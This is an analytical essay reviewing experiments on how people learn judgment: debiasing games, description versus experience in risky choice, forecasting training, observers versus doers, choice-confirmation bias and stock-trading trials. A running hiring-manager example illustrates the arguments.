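The closest comparison for judgment itself comes from research on cognitive biases, which are errors people make in a predictable direction. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge and colleagues, 2015) compared a computer game with an instructional video, both about biases that cause trouble for intelligence analysts. One was confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what you already think. Another was the tendency to attribute people's actions to their character when their circumstances explain them better. A hiring manager makes this mistake if she decides that a candidate is careless because his last project failed, when it failed because his supplier went bankrupt.

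In the first game, the player searches for a missing neighbor and has to make judgments about people and evidence. Each part is followed by an explanation of the biases, feedback on how much the player's choices showed them, and new problems to practise on. The video defines the same biases, acts out examples and suggests ways to avoid them, but viewers don't make any choices. A second experiment used a different game and video, covering three other biases.

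The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately, and the videos by at least 19%. Two months or more later, the reductions were at least 24% for the games and at least 19% for the videos. Practice with personal feedback therefore did better than watching, but the videos did surprisingly well, and most of their effect lasted. The games also took longer and gave players explanations as well as practice. The results suggest that adding practice to explanation helps, but they don't show that explanation alone can't improve judgment.

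People taking Morewedge's tests could tell that they were being checked for bias. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge removed that cue in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They gave a training game to 290 graduate students in three professional programs. The students also had to solve a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and nobody told them it was related to the game. Depending on how their sessions were scheduled, some students played the game before the case and others after it.

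Students who had already played the game were less likely to choose the inferior option, which confirmed the case's initial hypothesis. Their written answers suggest that they were less one-sided in searching for support. This is good evidence that people applied what they had learned in one setting to a different problem. But every student played the game at some point, and none watched a video or read a chapter instead, so the experiment doesn't show whether reading would have worked as well. The timetable was also not truly random.

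In nearly all of these studies, somebody knew the right answer in advance, so the feedback could be quick and correct. A manager making a real hire has no known answer to check her decision against. The learners also risked no more than a few marks if they got an exercise wrong. The Ugandan vendors later made decisions with their own money, but this was true of both the active group and those who had heard the lecture, so having money at risk can't explain why the active group saved more. The experiments give a manager good reason to practise on cases with feedback, but they don't compare that with making the hire herself and dealing with the consequences.

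## What does reading teach that experience does not?

A manager can learn from her own hires only about events she experiences, and some of the events she most needs to know about are rare. Suppose one new hire in fifty steals from the company. If she hires twenty people, the chance that none of them is a thief is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. About two in three such managers would therefore never encounter the problem, and might reasonably conclude that background checks waste money.

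The other third would get the opposite impression, because one thief in twenty hires is a rate of 5%, two and a half times the true figure. Nobody can observe a rate of 2% in twenty hires. The manager would need 35 hires for an even chance of meeting a single thief, and 149 for a 95% chance. A security firm with records of 10,000 hires would find about 200 thieves and could publish the rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, and the manager could read that figure in a minute. The best argument for reading is probably that it gives people access to far more outcomes than they could ever live through.

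Even a manager who hires a thief may not keep the lesson for long. Suppose she correctly puts the risk at 2% and updates her estimate after each hire by the usual rule, with a learning rate of 0.2. Hiring a thief would raise her estimate to 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98 = 0.216, or about 22%. Ten honest hires would bring it back to about 2%, and ten more would lower it to 0.25%. She would be much too suspicious at first and much too trusting later, although the risk never changed.

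### The description–experience gap

Psychologists study this problem with small gambles. Some people read the odds of each option, while others try the options repeatedly and see the outcomes. Researchers call the difference between the two groups' choices the description–experience gap.

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Hertwig, Barron and colleagues gave 100 students in Haifa a series of choices between two options, with points worth two cents each. Half the students read the odds. The rest saw two buttons on a screen and could click each one as often as they liked to see what it paid before making one choice that counted.

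| Gamble | Safe option | Chose the gamble after reading | Chose the gamble after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 points | Win 3 points | 36% | 88% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 points | Win 3 points | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32 points | Lose 3 points | 36% | 72% |

Compared with the students who had read the odds, those who sampled gambled more often when the rare result was bad and less often when it was good. In both cases, they acted as if the rare result mattered less. Only 25 students in each group faced each choice, so the percentages are rough, but the differences are large.

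Most students who sampled stopped early. The median was 15 clicks, or about seven on each button. Of the 25 students who could have won 32 points, 18 never saw that result. Across all the gambles, 78% of students saw the rare result less often than the odds implied.

Hertwig and colleagues suggest this may be one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccines. Parents who looked up the combined vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough could read that about one child in 14,000 had a seizure afterwards. A doctor who had vaccinated 1,000 children would have a 93% chance of never having seen one. The doctor may know the same statistic but find it less worrying than the parents do.

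*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The gap averaged 9.7 percentage points on one definition and 13.4 on another. It was about 20 points when people chose between a gamble and a safe option, but much smaller when both options were risky, perhaps because the effects of rare results on both sides partly cancelled out. When there was a safe option, the gap was also larger for rarer events.

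Small samples were the largest cause of the gap. When people could stop whenever they liked, they took a median of 20 draws, and in 36% of cases they missed at least one possible result. When researchers reduced or removed this problem, for instance by making people draw 100 times, the gap still averaged 14.8 points. Many of those studies offered a safe option, so the fairest comparison is probably with the 20-point gap, which would mean that more than half of it remained. This estimate is rough because individual results ranged from 3.5 to 26.1 points and some of the methods changed how people sampled.

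Wulff and colleagues also looked at cases in which people had, by luck or design, seen each result about as often as the true odds implied. They still found a gap in five of the six gambles with enough data. This may be partly because people's choices followed their later draws more closely than their earlier ones. That happened only when people chose when to stop drawing, so it may have more to do with what makes people stop than with forgetting.

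However, people who read the odds often give rare events too much weight. They worry too much about unlikely losses and hope too much for unlikely gains. In the first of Hertwig's gambles, an 80% chance of 4 points is worth 3.2 points on average, so the students who sampled made the better choice. Researchers disagree about whether people who sample give rare events too little weight, or just less than readers do. Starmer, Cubitt and Kopsacheilis (2022) found that people generally gave rare events too much weight even after learning about them by sampling.

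A manager who reads about theft will know that it happens and roughly how often, but she may overreact. Wulff and colleagues cite research suggesting that people often choose best when they have both a description and some experience. The manager might read the published rate first and then look through the files of a few dozen past hires, most of whom stole nothing.

### Can an hour of training improve forecasts?

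Knowing the odds doesn't help people much if they can't apply them to a particular case. Some of the best evidence that instruction helps with this comes from forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a research agency serving the US intelligence services, began sponsoring in 2011. University teams recruited volunteers to estimate the probability of world events, such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 1 January 2012.

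*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment that one of these teams, the Good Judgment Project, ran in the first two years. The team randomly assigned some forecasters to about 45 minutes of online training in probability and others to none. The training taught people to start from a reference class, a group of similar past cases. For Berlusconi, a forecaster might ask how often prime ministers with shaky majorities lose office within a few months. The training also covered averaging several estimates and avoiding overconfidence, and included questions to check understanding.

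These are the average Brier scores of forecasters who worked alone, on questions that stayed open for at least a month:

| | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year, no training | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| First year, probability training | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Second year, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Second year, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

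The project used Brier's original version of the score, in which someone who answers 50% to every yes-or-no question gets 0.50 rather than 0.25. Trained forecasters did better in every period, but not by much. A forecaster who gave the same probability to the correct answer on every yes-or-no question would have to raise that probability from about 55% to about 58% to improve her score from 0.40 to 0.36. Still, this is a decent improvement for 45 minutes of training, especially as the benefit lasted for months.

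The project continued the experiment for two more years. Trained forecasters beat untrained ones in all four years, by 6% to 12%, although the training never took more than an hour. By contrast, people who had already spent a year or more in the tournament did not score significantly better than newcomers, even though they had made dozens of forecasts and could see their scores. This is weaker evidence than the training result, because people were not randomly assigned to be veterans. Practice still had some value, because people who revised their forecasts more often tended to be more accurate. Researchers from the project report in Scientific American that trained forecasters changed their minds in smaller and more frequent steps.

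Other researchers dispute these results. Forecasters chose which questions to answer and when, so a person could look skilled by picking easy questions and waiting until the answer was nearly obvious. Mellers and colleagues adjusted for how hard each question was, and found that training still helped after they accounted for when people first forecast and how often they updated. But *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (Hauenstein and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data with a statistical model that separates forecasting ability from these choices. In the best-fitting models, the effects of training and teamwork on ability shrank or vanished, and in some cases became negative.

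Mellers, in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, replies that a good forecaster needs to choose questions and time forecasts well. She proposes a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions in the same period. Both sides have a point. A manager who puts off a decision until a reference arrives is using good judgment, but if she has to choose by Friday, she needs to judge well from the information she has. The tournament doesn't show how much the training would help her in that case.

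In a smaller study, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice ran a college football forecasting tournament in which 153 business students all had to forecast the same schedule of games, making 52 forecasts over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour of training in an app modestly reduced overconfidence and improved Brier scores. The study was exploratory and relied on matching similar students, so it adds only a little support.

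### A strategy course and a prompt to learn about investing

Business schools claim to teach a broader kind of judgment than forecasting. Heshmati and Csaszar (2023), in *Learning Strategic Representations*, tested 2,269 MBA students before and after the core strategy course at a large American business school. The students watched videos about four real companies, predicted whether each company would succeed, and listed the strengths and weaknesses of its strategy. Heshmati and Csaszar randomized the order, so that some students saw a given company before the course and similar students saw it afterwards, and compared the two groups' answers.

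After the course, students' predictions matched what happened to the companies more closely. They wrote more and in more detail, and paid more attention to competitors and the industry and less to what they would notice as customers. They became more confident in their opinions but also more aware of how uncertain strategic decisions are. Students who had known less about business, and those with higher cognitive ability, changed more in how they thought about the cases.

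MBA students typically have about five years of work experience, so the course seems to have taught them something their jobs had not. But because every student took the course, there was no comparison group, and it is hard to rule out other causes, such as other classes or getting used to the exercise. The course also relied heavily on case discussions, so the study did not test reading alone.

Heshmati and Csaszar discuss the objection that strategy may be too hard to teach, because each problem is new and feedback on decisions is scarce, late and unreliable. These conditions are at least as serious a problem for learning strategy on the job. A chief executive may make only a few major acquisitions in her career, whereas a student can study dozens made by others.

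The forecasters and MBA students had little money at risk. *Digital Transmission of Financial Knowledge* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied people who were deciding what to do with their own savings. A large Chinese investment platform randomly selected users who had never invested through it and sent them messages promoting its free financial information, which included videos, discussion forums and columns by advisers. The researchers compared 62,293 users who received a message in January 2023 with the same number who did not.

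Only 1,299 of the users who received a message, or 2.1%, looked at the information in the following month, compared with 34 of the others. Because the platform chose recipients at random, the researchers could estimate how the information affected the few people who responded. They found that using it made people more likely to invest in shares and to spread their money across different funds. It also improved their risk-adjusted returns, or returns relative to how much their investments fluctuated in value, over the next one, three and six months. After six months of repeated messages, the response rate had risen to 28.9%.

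This is weak evidence about judgment. The platform offered the information together with an automated adviser that recommended investments, and people can follow good recommendations without getting better at choosing for themselves. The control group also had almost no money in mutual funds, so some of the improvement in diversification reflects people starting to invest. Still, the study suggests that people can make better financial decisions without first losing money on bad ones, though they may need a lot of reminding.

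### Should explanation come first?

In 2006, the educational psychologists Paul Kirschner, John Sweller and Richard Clark argued that teachers should explain things to beginners before asking them to solve problems. They criticised several popular methods that give learners little guidance, including experiential learning. Their argument starts from working memory, which holds what a person is currently thinking about. It can handle only a few new items at once, and fewer if the person has to combine them. Long-term memory has no comparable limit, so experts can recognise a familiar pattern and treat it as a single item.

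Beginners don't have these patterns yet. When they try to solve an unfamiliar problem, they have to keep track of the goal, what they have tried and what they might try next. This can use up so much working memory that they learn little from the attempt, even if they find the answer. A new manager interviewing a job candidate for the first time, for example, has to listen, take notes, think of the next question and remember what the job requires. She may be too busy to notice that the candidate has avoided a question about his last employer. If she had already learned a set of questions and what good answers sound like, she would have more attention to spare.

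Experiments on worked examples, which are problems with the solution written out step by step, support this argument. Beginners in subjects such as algebra often learn more from studying them than from solving the same problems themselves. The advantage shrinks as they learn more and can eventually reverse, because explanations of what they already know get in the way. On this view, a manager should read and study examples early on and rely more on practice later. This is nearly the opposite of Aristotle's view that people should get experience first and read later.

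Manu Kapur, a learning scientist at ETH Zurich, argues that learners often benefit from attempting a problem before anyone explains how to solve it, even though most of them fail, and he calls this productive failure. In one of his lessons, students receive the yearly goal totals of several footballers and invent a way to measure who is most consistent. They may try averages, ranges or the change from one year to the next, and usually don't find the standard method. The teacher then compares their attempts with the standard deviation and explains what each one misses. Kapur thinks students understand the explanation better because they have used what they already know and seen where it falls short.

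In 2021, Tanmay Sinha and Kapur combined 53 studies that compared trying problems before instruction with having instruction first. Students who tried problems first scored about 0.36 standard deviations higher, and the advantage was larger in studies that followed Kapur's design closely. But instruction first worked better for children in the second to fifth grades, and for general skills that apply across subjects. The exception for general skills could matter here, because judgment may be more like a general skill than a single concept such as the standard deviation. Most of the evidence also comes from mathematics and science, where the teacher knows the right answer.

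Both sides think that beginners need someone to explain the correct method and shouldn't have to work it out from results alone. They disagree mainly about whether a short attempt should come before the explanation. A company that wanted to try Kapur's approach could ask new managers to choose among several past candidates, then show them the research on hiring and explain what they had overlooked.

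That would be very different from letting the managers hire people for two years and hoping they work it out. Kapur's students find out what they missed within an hour or two, and lose nothing by failing. A manager who skips a background check may never find out that it was a mistake, or may find out only after someone has stolen from the company.

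## Does deciding teach more than watching someone else decide?

The players of Morewedge's debiasing games made choices and got feedback on their own mistakes. People who watched the videos did neither, so either the choices or the feedback could explain why the players improved more. Yoked experiments separate the two by showing an observer everything the doer sees while letting only the doer choose. Researchers have run them with toddlers, children and students, and the doers don't always learn more.

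### Predicting and watching

The amount of water an object pushes aside when fully underwater depends only on its size, but many children aged five to seven think it depends on the object's weight or material. In *Do it yourself*, Brod, Holstein and colleagues (2025) used this mistake to test whether children learn more by making predictions or by watching someone else make them.

The participants were 95 children at a science museum in Germany. On each trial, a screen showed two balls of different sizes and materials. Children in the active group predicted which ball would displace more water and then saw the answer. Children in the other group saw another child's prediction, pressed the same button to confirm that they had noticed it, and then saw the answer. Everyone saw the same 34 pairs in the same order.

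An observer in a yoked experiment often sees choices that she would never have made. She may spend her time wondering why the other person made them, which puts her at an unfair disadvantage. Brod and colleagues addressed this by simulating the other child. They first gave each observer a short test to estimate how strongly she believed that size, weight or material determined how much water an object displaces. A computer model then calculated what an ideal learner who started with similar beliefs would predict on each trial, updating those beliefs after every answer. A girl who thought that lead always displaces the most water would see the other child start with the same idea and then give it up. The model correctly predicted about 80% of the answers from children in the active group, and most of the differences arose because real children learned a little more slowly.

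| Share of answers correct | Children who predicted | Children who watched |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| After | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Transfer test | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The transfer test used new problems, such as comparing a stone with a beach ball or marking how high the water would rise in a glass.

The children who predicted did better on both tests, but the evidence is weaker than the table suggests. Brod and colleagues used one-tailed significance tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. They had committed to this in advance, but on a two-tailed test the transfer result would have a p-value of about 0.08 and miss the usual cutoff of 0.05. The children who predicted also started slightly ahead. They improved by 0.46 and the observers by 0.40, a difference that was not statistically significant, though scores near the top of the scale may have hidden a larger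 difference. Most of the evidence for better transfer came from one of the transfer test's three parts.

Children who made predictions felt more in charge of the task, though they didn't enjoy it more. Those who felt more in charge did somewhat better on the immediate test but not on the transfer test, so a sense of control can explain only part of the result. Brod and colleagues also suggest that predicting makes children compare their theory with what happens.

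If that is right, people could get the benefit without owning a decision. The children's predictions did not affect what they saw next, and wrong ones had no consequences. Someone only watching could do the same by writing down a guess first. The observers in the museum had little chance to do this, because the other child's answer appeared before they had to think of their own.

### Adults learning hidden rules

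*The influence of sense of agency on learning structured regularities* (Haxhi, Woźniak and Wykowska, 2026) found a similar advantage in 174 adults. On each trial, participants saw two strings of six symbols, one that followed a set of hidden rules and one that followed different rules. People in the active group moved an arrow to the string they thought was correct and then learned whether they were right. In the passive group, a computer moved the arrow on eight trials out of ten, and participants moved it on the other two. The computer began by guessing and improved to about 90% correct by the end.

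The active group was more accurate, but it was already ahead in the first block of 20 trials, and both groups improved at about the same rate over the remaining seven blocks. If making choices had helped people learn the rules, the gap should probably have widened. People who controlled the arrow may just have paid more attention to each pair, or had more practice at responding.

Haxhi and colleagues suggest that the active group could pick the strings that best tested their current theory. This seems inconsistent with the design, because every pair contained one correct string and one incorrect one, so the feedback identified both, whichever string a person or the computer picked. The two groups therefore got much the same information, although the passive group had less time, with sessions of about 25 minutes rather than 30. Haxhi and colleagues also seem to have recruited the groups in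 alternating batches, which controls for differences between them less well than random assignment.

### When observers choose better

The economists Antonio Merlo and Andrew Schotter found the opposite in *Learning By Not Doing* (2001). They gave students at New York University a problem that is easy to explain but hard to solve. A player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the computer adds a random number between −40 and 40 to get the player's total. A computerized opponent always picks 37 and gets its own random number. If the player's total is higher, she wins 29 francs (an invented currency). Otherwise she gets 17.2. Either way, she pays her number squared, divided by 500.

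A higher number makes winning more likely but costs more. Since winning is worth an extra 11.8 francs, a player can expect to earn:

expected payoff = 17.2 + 11.8 × chance of winning − (number)² / 500

Working this out from the rules gives roughly these results:

| Number chosen | Chance of winning | Cost in francs | Expected payoff in francs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14% | 0 | 18.90 |
| 20 | 31% | 0.80 | 20.06 |
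| 37 | 50% | 2.74 | 20.36 |
| 50 | 65% | 5.00 | 19.86 |
| 65 | 79% | 8.45 | 18.06 |
| 100 | 98% | 20.00 | 8.73 |

The best choice is 37. Raising the number by one from there adds about 1.25 percentage points to the chance of winning, which is worth 0.0125 × 11.8 = 0.1475 francs, and increases the cost by almost exactly the same amount.

The doers played 75 rounds at one cent per franc, so they earned about 20 cents a round. An observer stood behind each doer and silently watched every number and payoff. After the observers left the room, Merlo and Schotter surprised the doers with one more round, in which each franc was worth 75 times as much. The observers then came back to play a single round for the same high stakes. Each doer and her observer had seen the same 75 rounds, so this last choice should show what each had learned from them.

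Among the 31 pairs, the doers' median choice was 50 and the observers' was 37. Twelve observers came within five of the best number, compared with five doers. In three pairs, both people chose the same number. In the other 28, the observer made the better choice 18 times.

The published payoffs understate how much better the observers chose. Merlo and Schotter list an expected payoff of 15.84 francs for choosing 100, but that choice costs 20 francs and wins at most 29, so it can't pay more than 9. They report an average of 19.4 francs for the doers' choices and 19.7 for the observers'. Recalculated from the rules, the averages are about 18.1 and 19.0, and the observer made the better choice in 19 pairs.

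### Is the result as strong as it looks?

Merlo and Schotter had told the observers, but not the doers, that they would later do a related experiment, so the observers may simply have paid more attention. The researchers therefore ran a second experiment with 35 pairs and told everyone in advance. The doers' median fell to 44 and the observers' was 42, so the gap nearly disappeared. Observers were still more likely to choose a number near the best one, with 23 of them choosing between 25 and 50, compared with 14 doers.

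A third experiment tested whether the doers had chosen carelessly because they had already earned some money. Merlo and Schotter paid each of 27 observers whatever her doer had earned, and again warned only the observers. The medians were 49 for doers and 45 for observers.

In each experiment, observers did better in a majority of the pairs that chose differently, but Merlo and Schotter used a lenient standard for significance, counting any result that chance would produce less than one time in ten. The evidence is stronger when the experiments are combined. By the published counts, observers made the better choice in 53 of 81 such pairs, and chance would produce a split that uneven less than one time in a hundred. The size of the advantage is much less certain. All three groups of observers had similar instructions, yet their medians were 37, 42 and 45, so the perfect median in the first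 experiment was probably partly luck.

The observers could also have found the right answer without learning anything, by copying the computerized opponent. Everyone knew that it always picked 37, which was the best choice for the player too. In the first experiment, six observers chose exactly 37, compared with one doer. Copying the opponent can be sensible, but it doesn't show that anyone had worked out how to weigh the cost against the chance of winning.

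Observers did much better when they had watched a successful player. Merlo and Schotter split the doers in the first experiment by how much they had earned over the 75 rounds. The better half's final choices were typically 13.5 away from 37, and their observers' were typically only 3 away. The worse half's were typically 32 away and their observers' 27, so watching a poor player helped very little. If the same is true of hiring, a trainee might learn more from watching an excellent interviewer than from conducting the interviews herself, but she would gain little from watching a bad one.

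### Why the doers might have learned less

Merlo and Schotter think that small payments after every round drew the doers' attention to their latest result. A doer who picked 60 and won might pick 60 again, and one who lost might try something else, without considering how the payoff depended on the number. She would also learn only about the numbers she tried. The observer only watched, so she could think about what other numbers would have earned. Merlo and Schotter offer this as a possible explanation and did not test it directly.

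Reacting to the latest result is a particularly poor strategy in this game. Choosing 37 rather than 50 earns half a franc more on average, but winning rather than losing changes the payoff by 11.8 francs. If a doer spent half of her 75 rounds on each number, luck alone would typically make her average earnings from the two differ by more than a franc, enough to hide the real difference. A player would have to find the best number by thinking about the rules, because 75 rounds of results would not help her much.

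Many jobs have the same problem. A manager who fills a vacancy every month may respond to how the last hire turned out, while a colleague who has watched her for a year notices that she always picks people from the same two universities. Merlo and Schotter argue that most markets pay people for each decision and give them no particular reason to stop and learn how things work. They don't claim that watching is always better, and they say nobody would expect to be able to fly a plane after watching from the cockpit.

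### Infants and toddlers who choose what to learn

Some experiments let very young children choose what to learn about. In *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning* (Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues, 2025), 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months saw unfamiliar objects on a screen. For a third of the infants, looking at an object for 0.7 seconds made a recorded voice name it. Another third heard the names in an order that one of those infants had produced, and the rest heard them in a random order. All three groups learned some of the names, and choosing made no difference. The data were about eight times as likely if choosing had no effect as if it did. But each group had only 25 infants, and those who could choose may not have realized that their gaze controlled anything.

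Ackermann, Lo and colleagues (2020), in *Word learning from a tablet app*, found that watching was better than choosing on one test and no different on another. They tested 130 German children aged roughly two to four. Some tapped one of two pictures to hear what the object was called, and others saw the same pictures and heard the same names without tapping. The children then heard a name and tried to tap the right picture. When there were two pictures, the researchers' statistical model put accuracy at about 79% for the observers and about 74% for the children who had chosen. When there were four, the groups did equally well.

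A second experiment with 32 Malay-speaking children gives a reason to doubt that the observers had learned more. The observers again tapped the right picture more often, but this time Ackermann and colleagues also filmed the children's eyes. When the children heard a name, both groups looked at the right object about equally. The children who had chosen may have known the answer but tapped the picture they liked, as they had been doing all along.

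The same problem could affect Merlo and Schotter's results. A doer who had picked numbers around 50 for 75 rounds might pick 50 again out of habit, even if she could have given a better answer after a few minutes' thought. The observer had no such habit. If habit explains the doers' worse choices, they failed to use the evidence rather than failed to understand it. Those choices would still matter, because habits affect decisions at work too.

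Older children sometimes benefit from being in control. Ackermann and colleagues cite an experiment in which six- to eight-year-olds who controlled a memory game recognized more of the objects, and still did a week later. Bazhydai and colleagues describe a mixed result with four- and five-year-olds. The children at first better remembered the names of objects they had chosen, but later better recognized the names of objects they had not chosen.

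### People learn more from good news about their own choices

Choosing may also change how people interpret results. Valérian Chambon, Stefano Palminteri and their colleagues had about a hundred people make repeated choices that won or lost money, some made freely and others dictated by the experimenters. According to *We prefer good news when it validates our own choices* (2020), a summary from the École normale supérieure in Paris, people gave more weight to good results than to bad ones after free choices, but equal weight to both after dictated ones. The researchers call this choice-confirmation bias. *Choice explains positivity and confirmation bias* reports that the bias was the same whether a choice meant pressing a button or holding back, so it seems to come from deciding rather than from moving.

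In the rule for updating estimates, this means that a person who chooses freely has two learning rates, a higher one for good news and a lower one for bad. Take the manager who hires career changers, and suppose that her rates are 0.3 after a success and 0.1 after a failure. Her colleague watches the same hires and uses 0.2 for both. (These rates are made up to show the effect and don't come from the experiments.)

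| Hire | Outcome | Manager's estimate | Colleague's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting guess | | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First | Success | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| Second | Failure | 0.585 | 0.48 |
| Third | Success | 0.71 | 0.584 |

More experience would not correct the manager's estimate. If half of all career changers work out, her estimate will settle at around 0.75. At that level a success raises it by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075 and a failure lowers it by 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075, so the two cancel out. Her colleague's estimate will stay near the correct figure of 0.50. The experiments didn't include people who only watched. Participants whose choices the experimenters dictated still won and lost the money, so it's a guess that observers would weigh successes and failures as evenly as those participants did.

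The bias may also affect what people learn about the options they turned down. The earlier paper *Confirmation bias in human reinforcement learning* reports experiments in which people also saw what the other option would have paid. They learned more from results that supported their own choice. A manager with this bias would learn more from a rejected candidate who failed at another firm than from one who was promoted there.

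*Cost-benefit trade-offs in decision-making and learning* found that people had higher learning rates after choosing freely than after following instructions. They would therefore learn faster from their own decisions, which helps when results are reliable but hurts when results are mostly luck.

A learner with this bias can still choose well. In simulations by Chambon and colleagues, players with the bias earned more, and more consistently, than players without it. Someone who gives little weight to an occasional bad result is more likely to stick with the better option. *Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* extends this result to simulated groups. These simulations reward picking the better option, and a player can do that even if she overrates both. But if the manager has to decide whether to hire a career changer or leave the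 job empty, it also matters whether the chance of success is 50% or 75%.

The bias might help explain why Merlo and Schotter's doers chose numbers that were too high. A player who picks 50 wins about 65% of the time, compared with half the time for one who picks the best number. Players who give extra weight to winning and little thought to the cost will therefore drift toward higher numbers. Nobody seems to have checked this using the doers' round-by-round choices.

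### Kittens and game-playing programs

There is also evidence that some learners need to act because only they can test their own mistakes. In 1963, the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein linked pairs of kittens so that one walked around and its movements carried the other through the same surroundings. Both saw much the same things, but only the kitten that walked learned to guide its movements properly by sight. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of this experiment with computer programs that learn to play Atari games. One program played, and an identically designed one learned from the record of its games, in the same order. The second program usually played much worse. When the active program overrated a move, trying the move corrected the error, but the passive one could keep overrating a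 move that the active one rarely made. Letting the passive program generate 10% to 20% of its own training data helped a lot, and 50% closed the gap. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, found the same problem across 31 tasks with a different kind of program. Learning only from expert play made the problem worse, because experts rarely get into the situations that a beginner's mistakes lead to. Programs that collected their own data only when they met something unfamiliar needed about 6% as much of it as the recorded data. This suggests that someone who learns mainly by watching might need to make only a few decisions herself to discover where she goes wrong. Unlike these programs, though, a person can ask why an expert made a choice, so the results probably exaggerate how much people lose by watching.

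### Which features of the task matter?

The reliability of the feedback probably explains some of the disagreement. The children in Brod's experiment saw the correct answer after every prediction, so a child who reacted strongly to being wrong moved toward the right answer. The doers in Merlo and Schotter's game saw results that depended mostly on luck, so reacting strongly to them didn't help. Hiring is closer to Merlo and Schotter's game.

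What the observers are trying to do also matters. Merlo and Schotter told their observers to pay attention because they would need what they saw. When they gave the doers the same warning, the doers' median choice improved from 50 to 44. Brod's observers only had to press the button that another child had supposedly pressed. An observer who is working out what she would do may be more like a doer than like someone who is waiting for the next screen. None of these experiments compared observers who made their own predictions with observers who did not, although that would be the most useful comparison for anyone designing a training program.

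Choosing their own evidence helps people who know what they need to find out. A toddler is likely to tap the prettier picture, which teaches her nothing extra. A manager who is new to hiring may not know what to test either, and might learn more by watching someone who does.

Observers in the laboratory also see much more than observers at work. Merlo and Schotter's observers saw every number, cost and payoff over the doer's shoulder. A trainee who sits in on an interview doesn't hear what her boss is thinking, and she may have moved to another department by the time the new hire succeeds or fails. She could easily end up with worse judgment than her boss just because she saw less, even if the act of deciding taught her boss nothing.

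## Does having something at stake improve learning?

The boss in that example also has more to lose than the trainee. If a new hire fails, the boss may miss her bonus or lose her colleagues' respect, and Taleb would say this exposure is what matters. Few experiments change only the stake, although several come close.

### Trading stocks without lessons

In *Trading Stocks Builds Financial Confidence and Compresses the Gender Gap*, Jha and Shayo (2025) randomly assigned 1,036 of 1,345 adults in Israel to receive $50 or $100 in assets that tracked real share prices, or in vouchers to buy such assets. The other 309 formed a control group. The investors were taught nothing about investing. For four to seven weeks, they received a weekly update and could buy or sell up to 10% of their holdings. Anyone who didn't enter a decision lost the amount they could have traded that week. At the end, the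 investors kept what their portfolios were worth.

J-PAL's *Reducing Gender Differences in Financial Literacy and Confidence in Israel*, a summary of the trial, reports that among 840 participants, trading raised women's scores on a financial literacy test by 7.9 percentage points and men's by 2.8. In the control group, women averaged 61% and men 75%. The test covered topics such as compound interest, inflation, and whether one company's shares are safer than a fund invested in many companies.

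Some of the women's gain may be confidence rather than knowledge. *Fearless Woman*, a working paper by Tabea Bucher-Koenen and colleagues, describes a survey experiment in which women often answered "do not know" to financial questions, but often chose the right answer when that option wasn't available. It attributes about a third of the gender gap in financial literacy to women's lower confidence. In the Israeli trial, trading raised women's correct answers by 7.9 points and cut their "don't know" answers by 5.1, so their wrong answers fell by about 2.8 points. Men's wrong answers fell by about as much, since their correct answers rose by 2.8 points and they said "don't know" as often as before. The rest of the women's gain could be new knowledge or a new willingness to answer.

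The women also became 45 percentage points less likely to consult a professional about their finances, a 95% fall relative to the control group. J-PAL points out that financial advisers often give women worse advice than they give men, so some of these women may be better off. But trading one asset for a few weeks and scoring somewhat higher on eight questions are not strong reasons to give up a good adviser.

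The trial can't show that the money caused the learning, because the control group didn't trade with play money or read about investing. The traders had money at risk, but they also made weekly decisions, saw the results, and received regular reminders of the stock market. Any of these could have raised their scores.

In an earlier working paper covering participants of all ages, *Trading Stocks Increases Financial Literacy and Compresses the Confidence Gender Gap* (Jha and Shayo, 2019), people who received $100 gained 4.4 points and those who received $50 gained 3.7. That difference is small enough to be chance, so doubling the stake did not clearly help. The paper also mentions a survey of American high school students in which those who had played a stock market game knew more about finance than those who hadn't. Students who had taken a semester-long class on managing money, without the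 game, knew no more than the rest. The students were not randomly assigned to play, but their results suggest that people might learn from trading without real money.

Participants probably didn't learn much from their own gains and losses either. Someone who holds shares in one telephone company for a month can't tell from the price that a fund is usually safer. But she could look it up, and Jha and Shayo designed the trial hoping that a stake would give people a reason to. They report that traders became more likely to follow financial news. Those who held an index fund were 12.4 points more likely than the control group to know that funds are safer than single shares, compared with 6.7 points for those who held a single company's shares. This fits the idea that people read about what they owned. If so, the trial is partly evidence that people learn by reading when they have a reason to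 read.

Overall, the gains were about as large as those from experiments that randomly assigned people to financial education classes. People's scores rose by 4.7 points if the price of their asset rose over the experiment and by 2.7 points if it fell, which doesn't fit well with the idea that losing money is what teaches people.

### Owners overreact to news

Answering general questions about finance is different from judging a particular investment. Hartzmark, Hirshman and Imas (2021) found in *Ownership, Learning, and Beliefs* that people learn less accurately about things they own than about things they don't.

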